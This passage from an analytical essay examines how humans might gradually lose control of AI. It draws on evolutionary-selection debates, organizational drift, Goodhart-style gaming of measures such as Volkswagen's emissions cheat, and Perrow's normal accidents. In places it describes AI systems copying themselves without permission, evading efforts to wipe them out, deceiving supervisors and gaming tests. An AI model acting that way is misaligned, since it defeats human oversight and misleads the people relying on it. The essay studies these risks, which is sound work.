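The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by choosing which dogs reproduce. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, as it is in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shows only that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, and then draws conclusions that require blind selection. They argue that AI systems have so far been domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

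This is a good objection, and one of Hendrycks' own examples supports it. He describes how the web browser Internet Explorer died out while Google's Chrome spread, but this happened because users found Internet Explorer slow, insecure and unable to display many websites. The users were acting as breeders, and they ended up with better browsers.

Competition among breeders can improve safety. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which compete for passengers who want to fly safely. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its developers understand less about how it works. They also stress that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because an army could breed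 AI systems for killing.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. They worry more about breeder scenarios. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, their main objection is that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't make the animals harder to control, while developers breed AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any human player without trying to escape. This shows that skill alone doesn't create a desire for power, but chess programs have a narrow task and almost nothing to gain by deceiving anyone.

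In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Simple arithmetic supports this. A system that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure, after which breeders would keep and copy it.

They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this copying didn't result from evolution, but say it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Any imperfect attempt to wipe out such systems would leave the ones best at evading it, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees and thinks AI will probably escape human control at some point. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and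 antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good.

Evolvable AI could change much faster than organisms in the wild. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, notes that such AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. But Boudry and Friederich argue that the more closely intelligent designers direct a process, the less reason there is to expect the results of blind selection. They extend this argument to AI systems that redesign themselves, which might plan their own development. Even if they are right, humans would no longer control that planning.

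Much of this dispute is irrelevant to a gradual loss of control. The growth model requires only that firms that delegate to AI grow faster than firms that don't. This can happen even if no AI system has drives of its own, and delegating firms may grow faster precisely because their software is obedient and reliable. The firms that choose which AI systems to use also compete with one another for customers. Airline passengers punish an airline for crashes, but few of them know or care whether its board still understands the software that plans its routes. Customers can therefore select for safe products while firms with less and less human control take over the market.

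### What would show strong selection

Under this model, the quantities to measure are how much faster delegating firms grow and how often firms switch in either direction. A growth gap of 3 percentage points would leave plenty of time, and a little resistance would offset it, while a gap of 18 points would leave about a decade. Simply comparing firms could exaggerate the effect of delegation, because well-managed firms may both grow faster and buy more AI. Better evidence would come from similar firms that got access to the same tools at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

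Economists who study productivity separate selection among firms from change within them. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in output per worker in American retail trade in the 1990s came from new shops that replaced less productive ones. In American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, they traced roughly half of productivity growth to improvements inside existing plants. The strength of selection therefore varies a great deal between industries. Researchers could use the same method to find out whether delegation spreads because cautious firms fail or because they change their minds. If they change their minds mainly out of fear of failing, a rule that binds all of them might stop the spread, though it would be less effective if they faced foreign competitors it didn't cover.

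For AI systems themselves, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties:

- whether a system can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it has ways to vary them, for example by rewriting its own code
- whether rewards, users or the market favour some variants over others
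- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers or other parts of the outside world

They would also require developers of high-impact systems to record each system's lineage. These records could help test Hendrycks' prediction directly. If a trait such as deceiving supervisors became more common over many generations despite developers' repeated efforts to remove it, and the deceptive versions were the ones that spread, that would be strong evidence that selection was overpowering design. A single deceptive model would not be strong evidence, because ordinary training can produce one without selection among lineages.

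## How organizations drift from their purposes

People can lose control of an organization even when it faces no competition. The only union in a trade, or an agency with a monopoly, can come to serve its leaders, its procedures or its statistics more than the purpose it was set up for. Sociologists and economists have described several ways this happens, most of which require no bad intentions.

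### Leaders whom members cannot replace

The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to Germany's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. It was the first socialist party with a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party was committed to democracy, but Michels found that a small group of officials ran it. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that the same would happen in any large organization, a claim he called the iron law of oligarchy.

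Michels began with the single worker, who cannot bargain with an employer alone and so needs an organization. Ten thousand members cannot debate every question, so they choose delegates. At first they control these delegates closely. Some English unions chose theirs by lot. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and every member's signature before he could negotiate over wages. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that everyone would learn enough to take over as leader.

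This works only while the job is simple. As the organization grows, its officials need to understand labour law, taxation and parliamentary procedure, so it starts to train specialists. The German party opened a school for them in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labour movement or found a post in it right after, and the other 40 had to go back to manual work.

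Specialists also learn much at work that members with other jobs have no time to learn. After a few years, nobody else can do the work at short notice. Michels considered this dependence the main cause of oligarchy, because it turns an offer to resign into a threat. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 Socialist deputies in Italy's parliament resigned after falling out with their party's members over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them. The owner of Hammer Co. depended on purchasing software in much the same way.

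Leaders can then use their position to keep it. In parts of Germany, party leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses. When young socialists began to organize on their own, party and union leaders set up a committee to guide them and took eight of its twelve seats. Michels admitted that leaders could lose to rival leaders, but he thought members only exchanged one set of rulers for another.

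The argument shows that leaders can ignore their members, but not that they want to. Michels explained the motive through psychology, arguing that officials get used to a steady income and a different way of life. Jacobin criticizes Michels but agrees that workers who become full-time politicians typically stop being working class, and sees "at least a tendency" for such officials to dominate large parties. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* presents oligarchy as a strong tendency and a serious obstacle to democracy. A tendency is easier to defend than an iron law, which a single lasting exception would refute.

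### Owners who no longer direct their companies

Shareholders can lose control of a company much as Michels thought members lose control of a party. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued this in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Means had published the main figures a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. He defined control as the actual power to choose most of a company's directors and tried to find out who had it in the 200 largest American companies outside finance, which held nearly half of the country's non-financial corporate wealth.

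| Who had control at the end of 1929 | Share of the companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| The management | 44% | 58% |
| Owners of a small stake, through a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Owners of a large minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
| Owners of a majority of the shares | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of all or nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver, after financial failure | 1% | almost none |

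Management control came about because shares were widely scattered. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned 0.34% of it, and the twenty largest together owned 2.7%. Small shareholders had little to gain by attending the annual meeting. They could ignore the election or sign their votes over to a committee that the existing management had chosen. Managers could therefore in effect choose their own successors, even if they owned almost none of the company.

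The most important legal device was a pyramid of companies, each owning just enough of the next to control it. With less than $20 million, the Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight large railways with assets of more than $2 billion. This concentration of power was planned. Only the spread of shares among thousands of owners resembles a gradual loss of control, since it left them without influence even if no one had set out to take it from them.

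The figures are rough. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and called many of his percentages "careful guesses". He also counted a company as management-controlled if its dominant shareholder was another management-controlled company, so some of the 44% did have a powerful shareholder. Later historians have disputed how completely ownership was separated from control, but few doubt that the separation was common in large American companies.

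According to *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004), the two writers also worried that managers no longer faced public pressure, and saw this as a danger to American democracy. This worry is separate from the one about shareholders, because a company that obeys its owners perfectly can still harm its neighbours. Managers with some independence from shareholders can spend money on cleaner factories as well as on private jets.

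### Rules and allies that change the purpose

Insiders can also lose sight of an organization's purpose. *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, another encyclopedia entry, describes the party leaders of Michels's day as having an interest in the organization's own survival and growth. Once that interest guides decisions, it has displaced the organization's original goal.

The sociologist Robert Merton explained in 1940 how conscientious officials can lose sight of their organization's purpose. An office that handles thousands of cases needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for it. This makes the office efficient in ordinary cases. Over time, however, the staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases the rule-makers never imagined, where following the rules defeats their purpose.

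Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone there on an American ship with an American expedition. The rule presumably existed to test an applicant's attachment to the country, and Balchen's service on the expedition was strong evidence of his.

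Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) described a different process, in which an agency gives up part of its purpose in return for support. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the South. Private power companies wanted to stop it, so it needed local allies. It let the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an association of better-off farmers, run much of its farm programme. In return, the colleges defended the TVA and its power programme.

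Selznick called this co-optation: an organization brings outsiders into its decisions to protect itself from them. But the outsiders then changed the TVA's policy. The farm programme did little for tenants and black farmers. The TVA gave up its plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, and its agricultural staff opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers. The TVA kept its dams and its independence, and its leaders could describe the arrangement as grassroots democracy. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* says that David Lilienthal, one of the TVA's first directors, portrayed self-serving compromises as visionary ideals.

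Historians disagree about how far the TVA drifted and how far others pushed it. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* re-examines Selznick's account and attributes the agency's early development to political conflict and "ruthless domination". If that is right, the farm programme changed partly because organized interests won a fight, not only through a gradual loss that nobody planned. Both explanations can be true, because a powerful group can more easily capture an agency that badly needs allies. Hargrove's *Prisoners of Myth* (1994) builds on Selznick and follows the TVA through six decades, from its heroic early years into decline.

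### Steering by numbers

Managers, voters and ministers can't watch everything an organization does, so they rely on measures. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control something. British economists had found a fairly stable relationship among the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. It broke down in the early 1970s, soon after the Bank began to rely on it. Such patterns are based on how people behaved before a policy existed, and people may behave differently in response to the policy.

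The psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly in 1979 that the more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will corrupt the work it is supposed to monitor. When President Nixon promised to reduce crime in Washington, for example, police recorded serious offences as minor ones, which distorted only the statistics. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, a company that was paid according to pupils' test results taught them the answers to questions on the test, which distorted the results and also replaced some of the children's education.

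A performance measure can do harm even when nobody cheats. Suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between task A, which the employer can measure, and task B, which it can't. The value of the work is the square root of the hours spent on A plus the square root of the hours spent on B, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The best division is five hours on each, which produces √5 + √5, or 4.47. If the employer rewards only A, the employee spends all ten hours on it and produces √10, or 3.16. The measured score rises by 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, while total value falls by 29%.

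An employee who still cares about task B will not abandon it completely. The table shows what happens if the reward makes A's results matter two or three times as much to the employee as B's.

| Weight on A compared with B | Hours on A | Measured score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | – | – |
| Twice as much | 8 | +26% | −5% |
| Three times as much | 9 | +34% | −11% |
| Only A counts | 10 | +41% | −29% |

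Most of the damage occurs when the employee takes the last two hours away from task B. In this example, a modest reward does little harm if the employee has some professional pride, but a reward strong enough to override that pride does a lot. The example ignores that rewards can also make people work longer, but the employee would have to spend twenty hours on A to make up for the loss of B. Either way, an employer who sees only the score would conclude that the scheme was a success.

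In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for a worker's time, rewarding one discourages work on the others. If an important task is impossible to measure and people will do some of it willingly, a fixed salary can work better than any bonus. Employers can also put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a bonus for the first job doesn't draw anyone away from the second. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later described a scenario in which people slowly lose control because measurable goals differ from what they want.

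Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood documented the effects of performance targets in the English health service in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). From 2001, the British government published a rating of zero to three stars for each health-service trust, based largely on whether the trust met a few targets. Managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved quickly. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004, even though more patients were coming.

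Some of the reported improvement was not real. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their recorded times. Services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside because the four-hour limit didn't start until the patients came in.

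The worst harm closely matched what the multitask model predicts. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. In a 2010 study, Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had not adopted the same regime. They found that the targets shortened waits for hospital treatment, and they found no sign that hospitals had neglected other care or that patients left in worse health. The targets may therefore have done more good than harm on average. But harm to a small number of people, such as the 25 in Bristol, may not show up in an average, and the government had no other measure that would have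 alerted it to them.

### Organizations that resisted or recovered

The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union, which represented North American printers. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two parties had competed for its leadership for decades, and sitting presidents regularly lost elections and left office.

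Several unusual conditions made this possible. Printers were well educated and many knew how to run a meeting, so leaders had less of a monopoly on skill. A union president earned little more than a printer, which made it easier to return to the trade after a defeat. Printers often worked at night and so spent their free time together, in clubs that the union's leaders did not control and where a new candidate could find supporters. Local unions were also older than the national one and guarded their independence.

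These conditions show which of Michels's steps can fail. Specialists become indispensable only if ordinary members lack their skills, and leaders cling to office partly because they would lose so much by leaving it. But Lipset and his colleagues thought few other unions had the same advantages, so the case limits Michels's theory more than it overturns it. The union's democracy also didn't save the trade from computers, which took over typesetting, and in the 1980s what was left of the union merged into a larger one.

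Shareholders sometimes win too. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove Robert Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. Stewart refused to resign and used the company's system for collecting shareholder votes against Rockefeller. Rockefeller, who held 14.5% of the shares, campaigned among the other owners and won 65% of the votes cast. Means doubted that anyone with less money and prestige could have won with a stake that size. In the same year, however, the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, whom critics accused of trying to turn customers into vegetarians, were driven out by a group of minority shareholders.

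Shareholders have since found it easier in one respect to control managers, because pension and investment funds now hold many of the shares that were once scattered among individual owners. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the board after several of the largest funds voted for its candidates. The people whose savings those funds held mostly had no part in the decision. Shareholders as a group had regained some control over company managers, but much of that control went to fund managers.

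Reform from outside can also work. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman studied local unions in northern California that had gone back to recruiting workers and organizing protests after years of mainly handling members' complaints. In a 2000 article, they found that the locals that changed most had been through a crisis that brought in new leaders, had staff with experience in other movements, and had help from the national union. The national headquarters had pushed for the change, although Michels would have expected it to resist.

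Recovery doesn't always last. In the 1990s the American health service for veterans closed hospital beds, opened local clinics and began to use performance measures to hold managers responsible for the quality of care. By 2000 it did better than Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, on 12 of 13 measures in one comparison. But it later set a target of seeing patients within 14 days, which led to the hiding of real waiting times. A retired doctor revealed this practice at the Phoenix hospital in 2014, and inspectors found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment there but were not on the official list.

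### Corporations as misaligned machines

Some writers think that corporations already behave like the AI systems people fear. In a 2017 essay, the science-fiction author Ted Chiang discussed a thought experiment in which an AI told to pick strawberries destroys civilization to make room for more fields. He compared this to a company that pursues growth without asking whether it should, and suggested that technology executives fear such an AI because it resembles their own firms. In a talk the same year, the novelist Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AI". On this view, a company is a machine for making money, with its staff as replaceable parts.

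Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows why the comparison between organizations and AI systems is attractive. The company installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognized a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators wanted clean air but measured emissions in the laboratory, so Volkswagen designed the cars to pass the laboratory test. An AI system that scores well without doing its task exploits the same kind of gap between what people want and what they measure. The comparison also explains why replacing a greedy executive may change little if the next one faces the same targets.

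The comparison is less accurate about corporations' goals. A machine with a fixed goal pursues only that goal, but a large company contains departments and managers who want different things and often settle for results that are good enough. Managers may prefer growth or a quiet life to profit, which was part of Berle and Means's complaint. Selznick's TVA was likewise a set of groups with different aims. Corporations are also slower and easier to restrain than Chiang's strawberry picker. They can't think much faster than the people in them, courts can dissolve them, and prosecutors can send their executives to prison.

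The most important difference is that a company is made up of people, who can refuse, leak and resign. At Volkswagen this gave some protection, but not much. According to American court documents, some engineers objected to the software, but a supervisor told them to continue and not get caught. The fraud went on for years before outside researchers tested the cars on the road. Even then the company kept misleading regulators, but in August 2015 an employee disobeyed his superiors and told the regulators the truth.

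Companies can punish employees who refuse to cooperate, and people who need their wages often keep quiet. But a fraud that requires hundreds of people to cooperate is harder to start and hide than one that requires five. Managers have to take this into account in advance, just as a state has to take account of citizens whose work and taxes it needs. The corporations that society has survived for centuries were full of people who could object, so that record is much less reassuring about a company that has replaced most of its staff with obedient software.

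## Accidents and cascades in tightly connected systems

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who knew that their software cheated, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had nothing to hide. On 28 March 1979, they followed their training and tried to keep the reactor safe, but within hours about half of its core had melted. A government commission asked the sociologist Charles Perrow to help investigate. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents before. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he concluded that some systems will eventually have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

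### Small failures that combine

The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves shut, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as designed, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Cooling water was escaping, but steam bubbles made another gauge read as if the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours after the accident began, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, and the crew closed a second valve on the same pipe.

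In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone, but designers cannot rehearse every combination. A plant with only 100 critical parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and about 3.9 million possible sets of four.

Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts sit close together, share supplies or do several jobs at once, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault affects the next stage and everyone can see why. Coupling is a separate matter. A tightly coupled system has little slack, a fixed sequence of steps and no time to wait, so a failure spreads before people can contain it. Perrow combined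 the two in a chart:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, welfare agencies |

Only systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling are prone to what Perrow called normal accidents, which are inherent in the system but may still be very rare. A dam is tightly coupled, and its failure can kill thousands of people, but its interactions are simple enough for engineers to understand why it failed. Universities have complex interactions and are full of surprises, but because they are loosely coupled, they can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision the next term.

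These systems also need both central control and local freedom, which conflict. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, and only the people at the top can see the whole system, so control has to be central. But when complex interactions produce an odd combination of faults, only the people closest to it can make sense of it, so they need freedom to act. Perrow saw no good way to have both. He wanted society to redesign or scale back the most dangerous systems, and to abandon some altogether.

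Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He denied that Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl were normal accidents, since people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. Many people also feared that on the night of 31 December 1999, computers unable to handle the year 2000 would bring down everything connected to them. Programmers had repaired many systems in advance. Others failed, including cash machines and traffic lights, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

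A more basic difficulty is that anyone can call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed, so the theory needs independent measures of both properties. Perrow cites a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that developed such measures for the petroleum industry and supported his theory, but evidence from one industry is limited.

### Margins that wear away

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen disagreed with Perrow about Bhopal and Chernobyl. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that ordinary work had long been moving towards an accident, and that neither one-off mistakes nor a coincidence of faults explains the disasters.

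In Rasmussen's model, an organization operates within three boundaries. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort.

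The people who run a complex system usually face costs and fatigue long before they have an accident. Backup protections make the danger even harder to see. If a ship has three safeguards against flooding and its crew neglects one, nothing happens. The neglect becomes routine, and someone in another department may relax a second safeguard without knowing about the first.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. Rasmussen's diagram of the accident includes equipment that had added weight to the ship, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, a transfer to a port with a different kind of berth, and managers who pressed crews to hurry. Different people had made the decisions behind these conditions at different times, and none of them could see the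 whole situation. Rasmussen thought that if one person's slip had not set off an accident like this, another slip would probably have done so later.

Competition caused much of the cost pressure on the ferry company, but a monopoly would drift too if its staff were short of time. The American space agency NASA had no commercial rival in 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how NASA came to accept the risk that destroyed it. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage and concluded that there was enough safety margin, and the flights continued. As more flights came back with damaged rings, the engineers began to accept damage within limits,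 and then widened the limits. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

Vaughan found that the managers behind the Challenger launch had followed NASA's rules at each step, although many accounts blame them for knowingly putting the schedule ahead of safety. In her account, schedule pressure mattered largely because it had become part of how everyone at NASA worked. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected to the cold, but they could not show a clear link between temperature and O-ring damage. The presidential commission on the disaster later found one in NASA's own records by including the undamaged flights. O-rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

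Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people use them up, as when drivers with better brakes drive less carefully. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they last. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. His model doesn't predict how fast an organization will drift, or when safety efforts will succeed. Air travel has become much safer over the decades despite intense cost pressure, so drift towards accidents is not inevitable.

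### The operator kept for emergencies

Automation can remove many human errors, but designers usually keep a person on hand for the cases they couldn't automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that person may not be able to handle them. A skilled operator brings a chemical process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skill fades without practice, so someone who has spent several years only watching screens may be a beginner again. The operator also has to take over when something is wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

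The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that workers who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time. Automatic controls may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until they no longer could.

People cannot simply watch more carefully, either. Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the person cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

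In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. One pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the crew never regained control. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators recommended more training in manual flying at high altitude.

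Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators take manual control for part of every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also thought that the best automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Automation may still prevent more accidents than lost skill causes, so her account doesn't imply that it makes systems more dangerous overall. But she worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

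### How a failure spreads among banks

Connections between organizations can protect them from small losses and expose them to large ones. Suppose each of twelve banks has assets of 100, with 20 lent to other banks and 80 to home buyers. Each bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is 5. A bank fails if its losses exceed its capital, and its lenders then lose everything they lent it.

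If a bank divides 20 in loans equally among j other banks, it loses 20/j when one of them fails. With three borrowers it loses 6.7 and fails, but with five it loses only 4 and survives. The table shows what happens if the banks form closed groups and each lends equally to all the others in its group.

| Banks in each group | Loss when one borrower fails | Most failures in all, if one bank fails first | If two fail first | If three fail first |
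|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

At first, adding links makes things worse, because a group of four has more banks to bring down and each is still too exposed to survive another's failure. Banks in larger groups can absorb a single failure, and when all twelve lend to one another they can absorb two. But a third failure raises each remaining bank's losses to 5.5, and the other nine fail too, for a total of twelve. With groups of six, the total would have been seven at most.

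Banks can also harm one another without lending to one another. If failing banks have to sell their home loans quickly and the price drops by 3%, every bank loses 2.4 on its loans and has only 2.6 of capital left. In the system of twelve banks, two failures are then enough to make all the others fail.

Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia, economists who studied such cascades, wrote the general condition for a bank to fail, which in simpler notation is:

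φ > (K − (1 − q)M) / L

Here, for a given bank, φ is the share of its bank borrowers that have failed, K is its capital, M is its home loans, q is their price as a share of the normal price, and L is its lending to other banks. At normal prices, the threshold in the example is 5/20, or 25%, so it takes three failures among the eleven bank borrowers to exceed it. After the 3% price drop, the threshold falls to 13%.

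Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, analysed banks with arbitrary patterns of links rather than the neat groups in the example. They found that more connections make contagion less likely but allow it to spread further when it happens, a property they called "robust-yet-fragile". They also warned that a system's survival of large shocks in the past doesn't show that it will survive future ones, because a similar shock may hit a weaker point. Their draft is dated March 2008, six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2011) similarly found that dense connections stabilize the system when shocks are below a certain size but spread the damage when shocks are larger.

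In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), the central banker Andrew Haldane and the ecologist Robert May argued that the banking system becomes less diverse when every bank spreads its investments widely to lower its own risk. The banks end up holding much the same investments, so one fall in prices can hurt all of them at once. Haldane and May recommended larger buffers and a more modular system, with divisions that work like firebreaks in a forest.

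These models treat banks as mechanical, but real banks can cut off a weak borrower in time, and governments can rescue one. Panic can also make matters worse. A large American money-market fund had only about 1% of its assets in Lehman's debt, but when that debt became nearly worthless, investors rushed to withdraw from this fund and then from others. Losses on loans between banks probably explain less of the 2008 crisis than such runs and falling asset prices do. The models still help show why a banking system can be unsafe even when each bank in it looks safe.

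### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

American share prices were already down more than 4% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated this "flash crash" and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their account begins with a fund company that started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (bets on the S&P 500 share index) to protect itself against a further fall. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

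The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This normally keeps a seller from swamping the market. But fast trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in many buyers who would hold them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these firms at one point traded 27,000 contracts within seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program with a 9% target sells 4,500 in the next minute instead of 900. The program could not detect that most of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands.

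*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records of every trade in the contract. The price fell by 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., waiting orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's computers then automatically paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still submit and cancel orders. Trading resumed with an auction. The price steadied, rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes and was almost back to its earlier level by 3:08 p.m.

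Meanwhile, the damage had spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., people made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Many of these people were small investors who had left standing orders to sell if the price fell.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The fast traders and the slower market-makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The 2014 version of the study concluded that the fast traders had made the fall worse but had not caused it. Waddell & Reed, the fund company that placed the order, defended itself in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, saying that the order was about 1% of the day's trading and that the market normally absorbed such orders easily.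 In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader with placing large fake orders that day. He later pleaded guilty, but how much he contributed to the fall remains in dispute.

Much of this fits Perrow's theory. A selling rule, a nervous market and fast trading were each manageable alone, but they combined too quickly for anyone to understand what was happening. The pause briefly loosened the coupling. Its timing is strong circumstantial evidence that it ended the fall, but one case cannot prove this, since buyers might have returned anyway. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, but this safety device added another part that could interact with the rest of the system. On 24 August 2015, trading paused more than 1,200 times, mostly in funds that traders could no longer price properly because some of the shares in them had stopped trading.

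### Organizations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to avoid the kinds of accidents Perrow examined. Their cases were American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. Serious accidents were rare on the carriers, even though jets take off and land on a short, crowded deck and the crew changes constantly.

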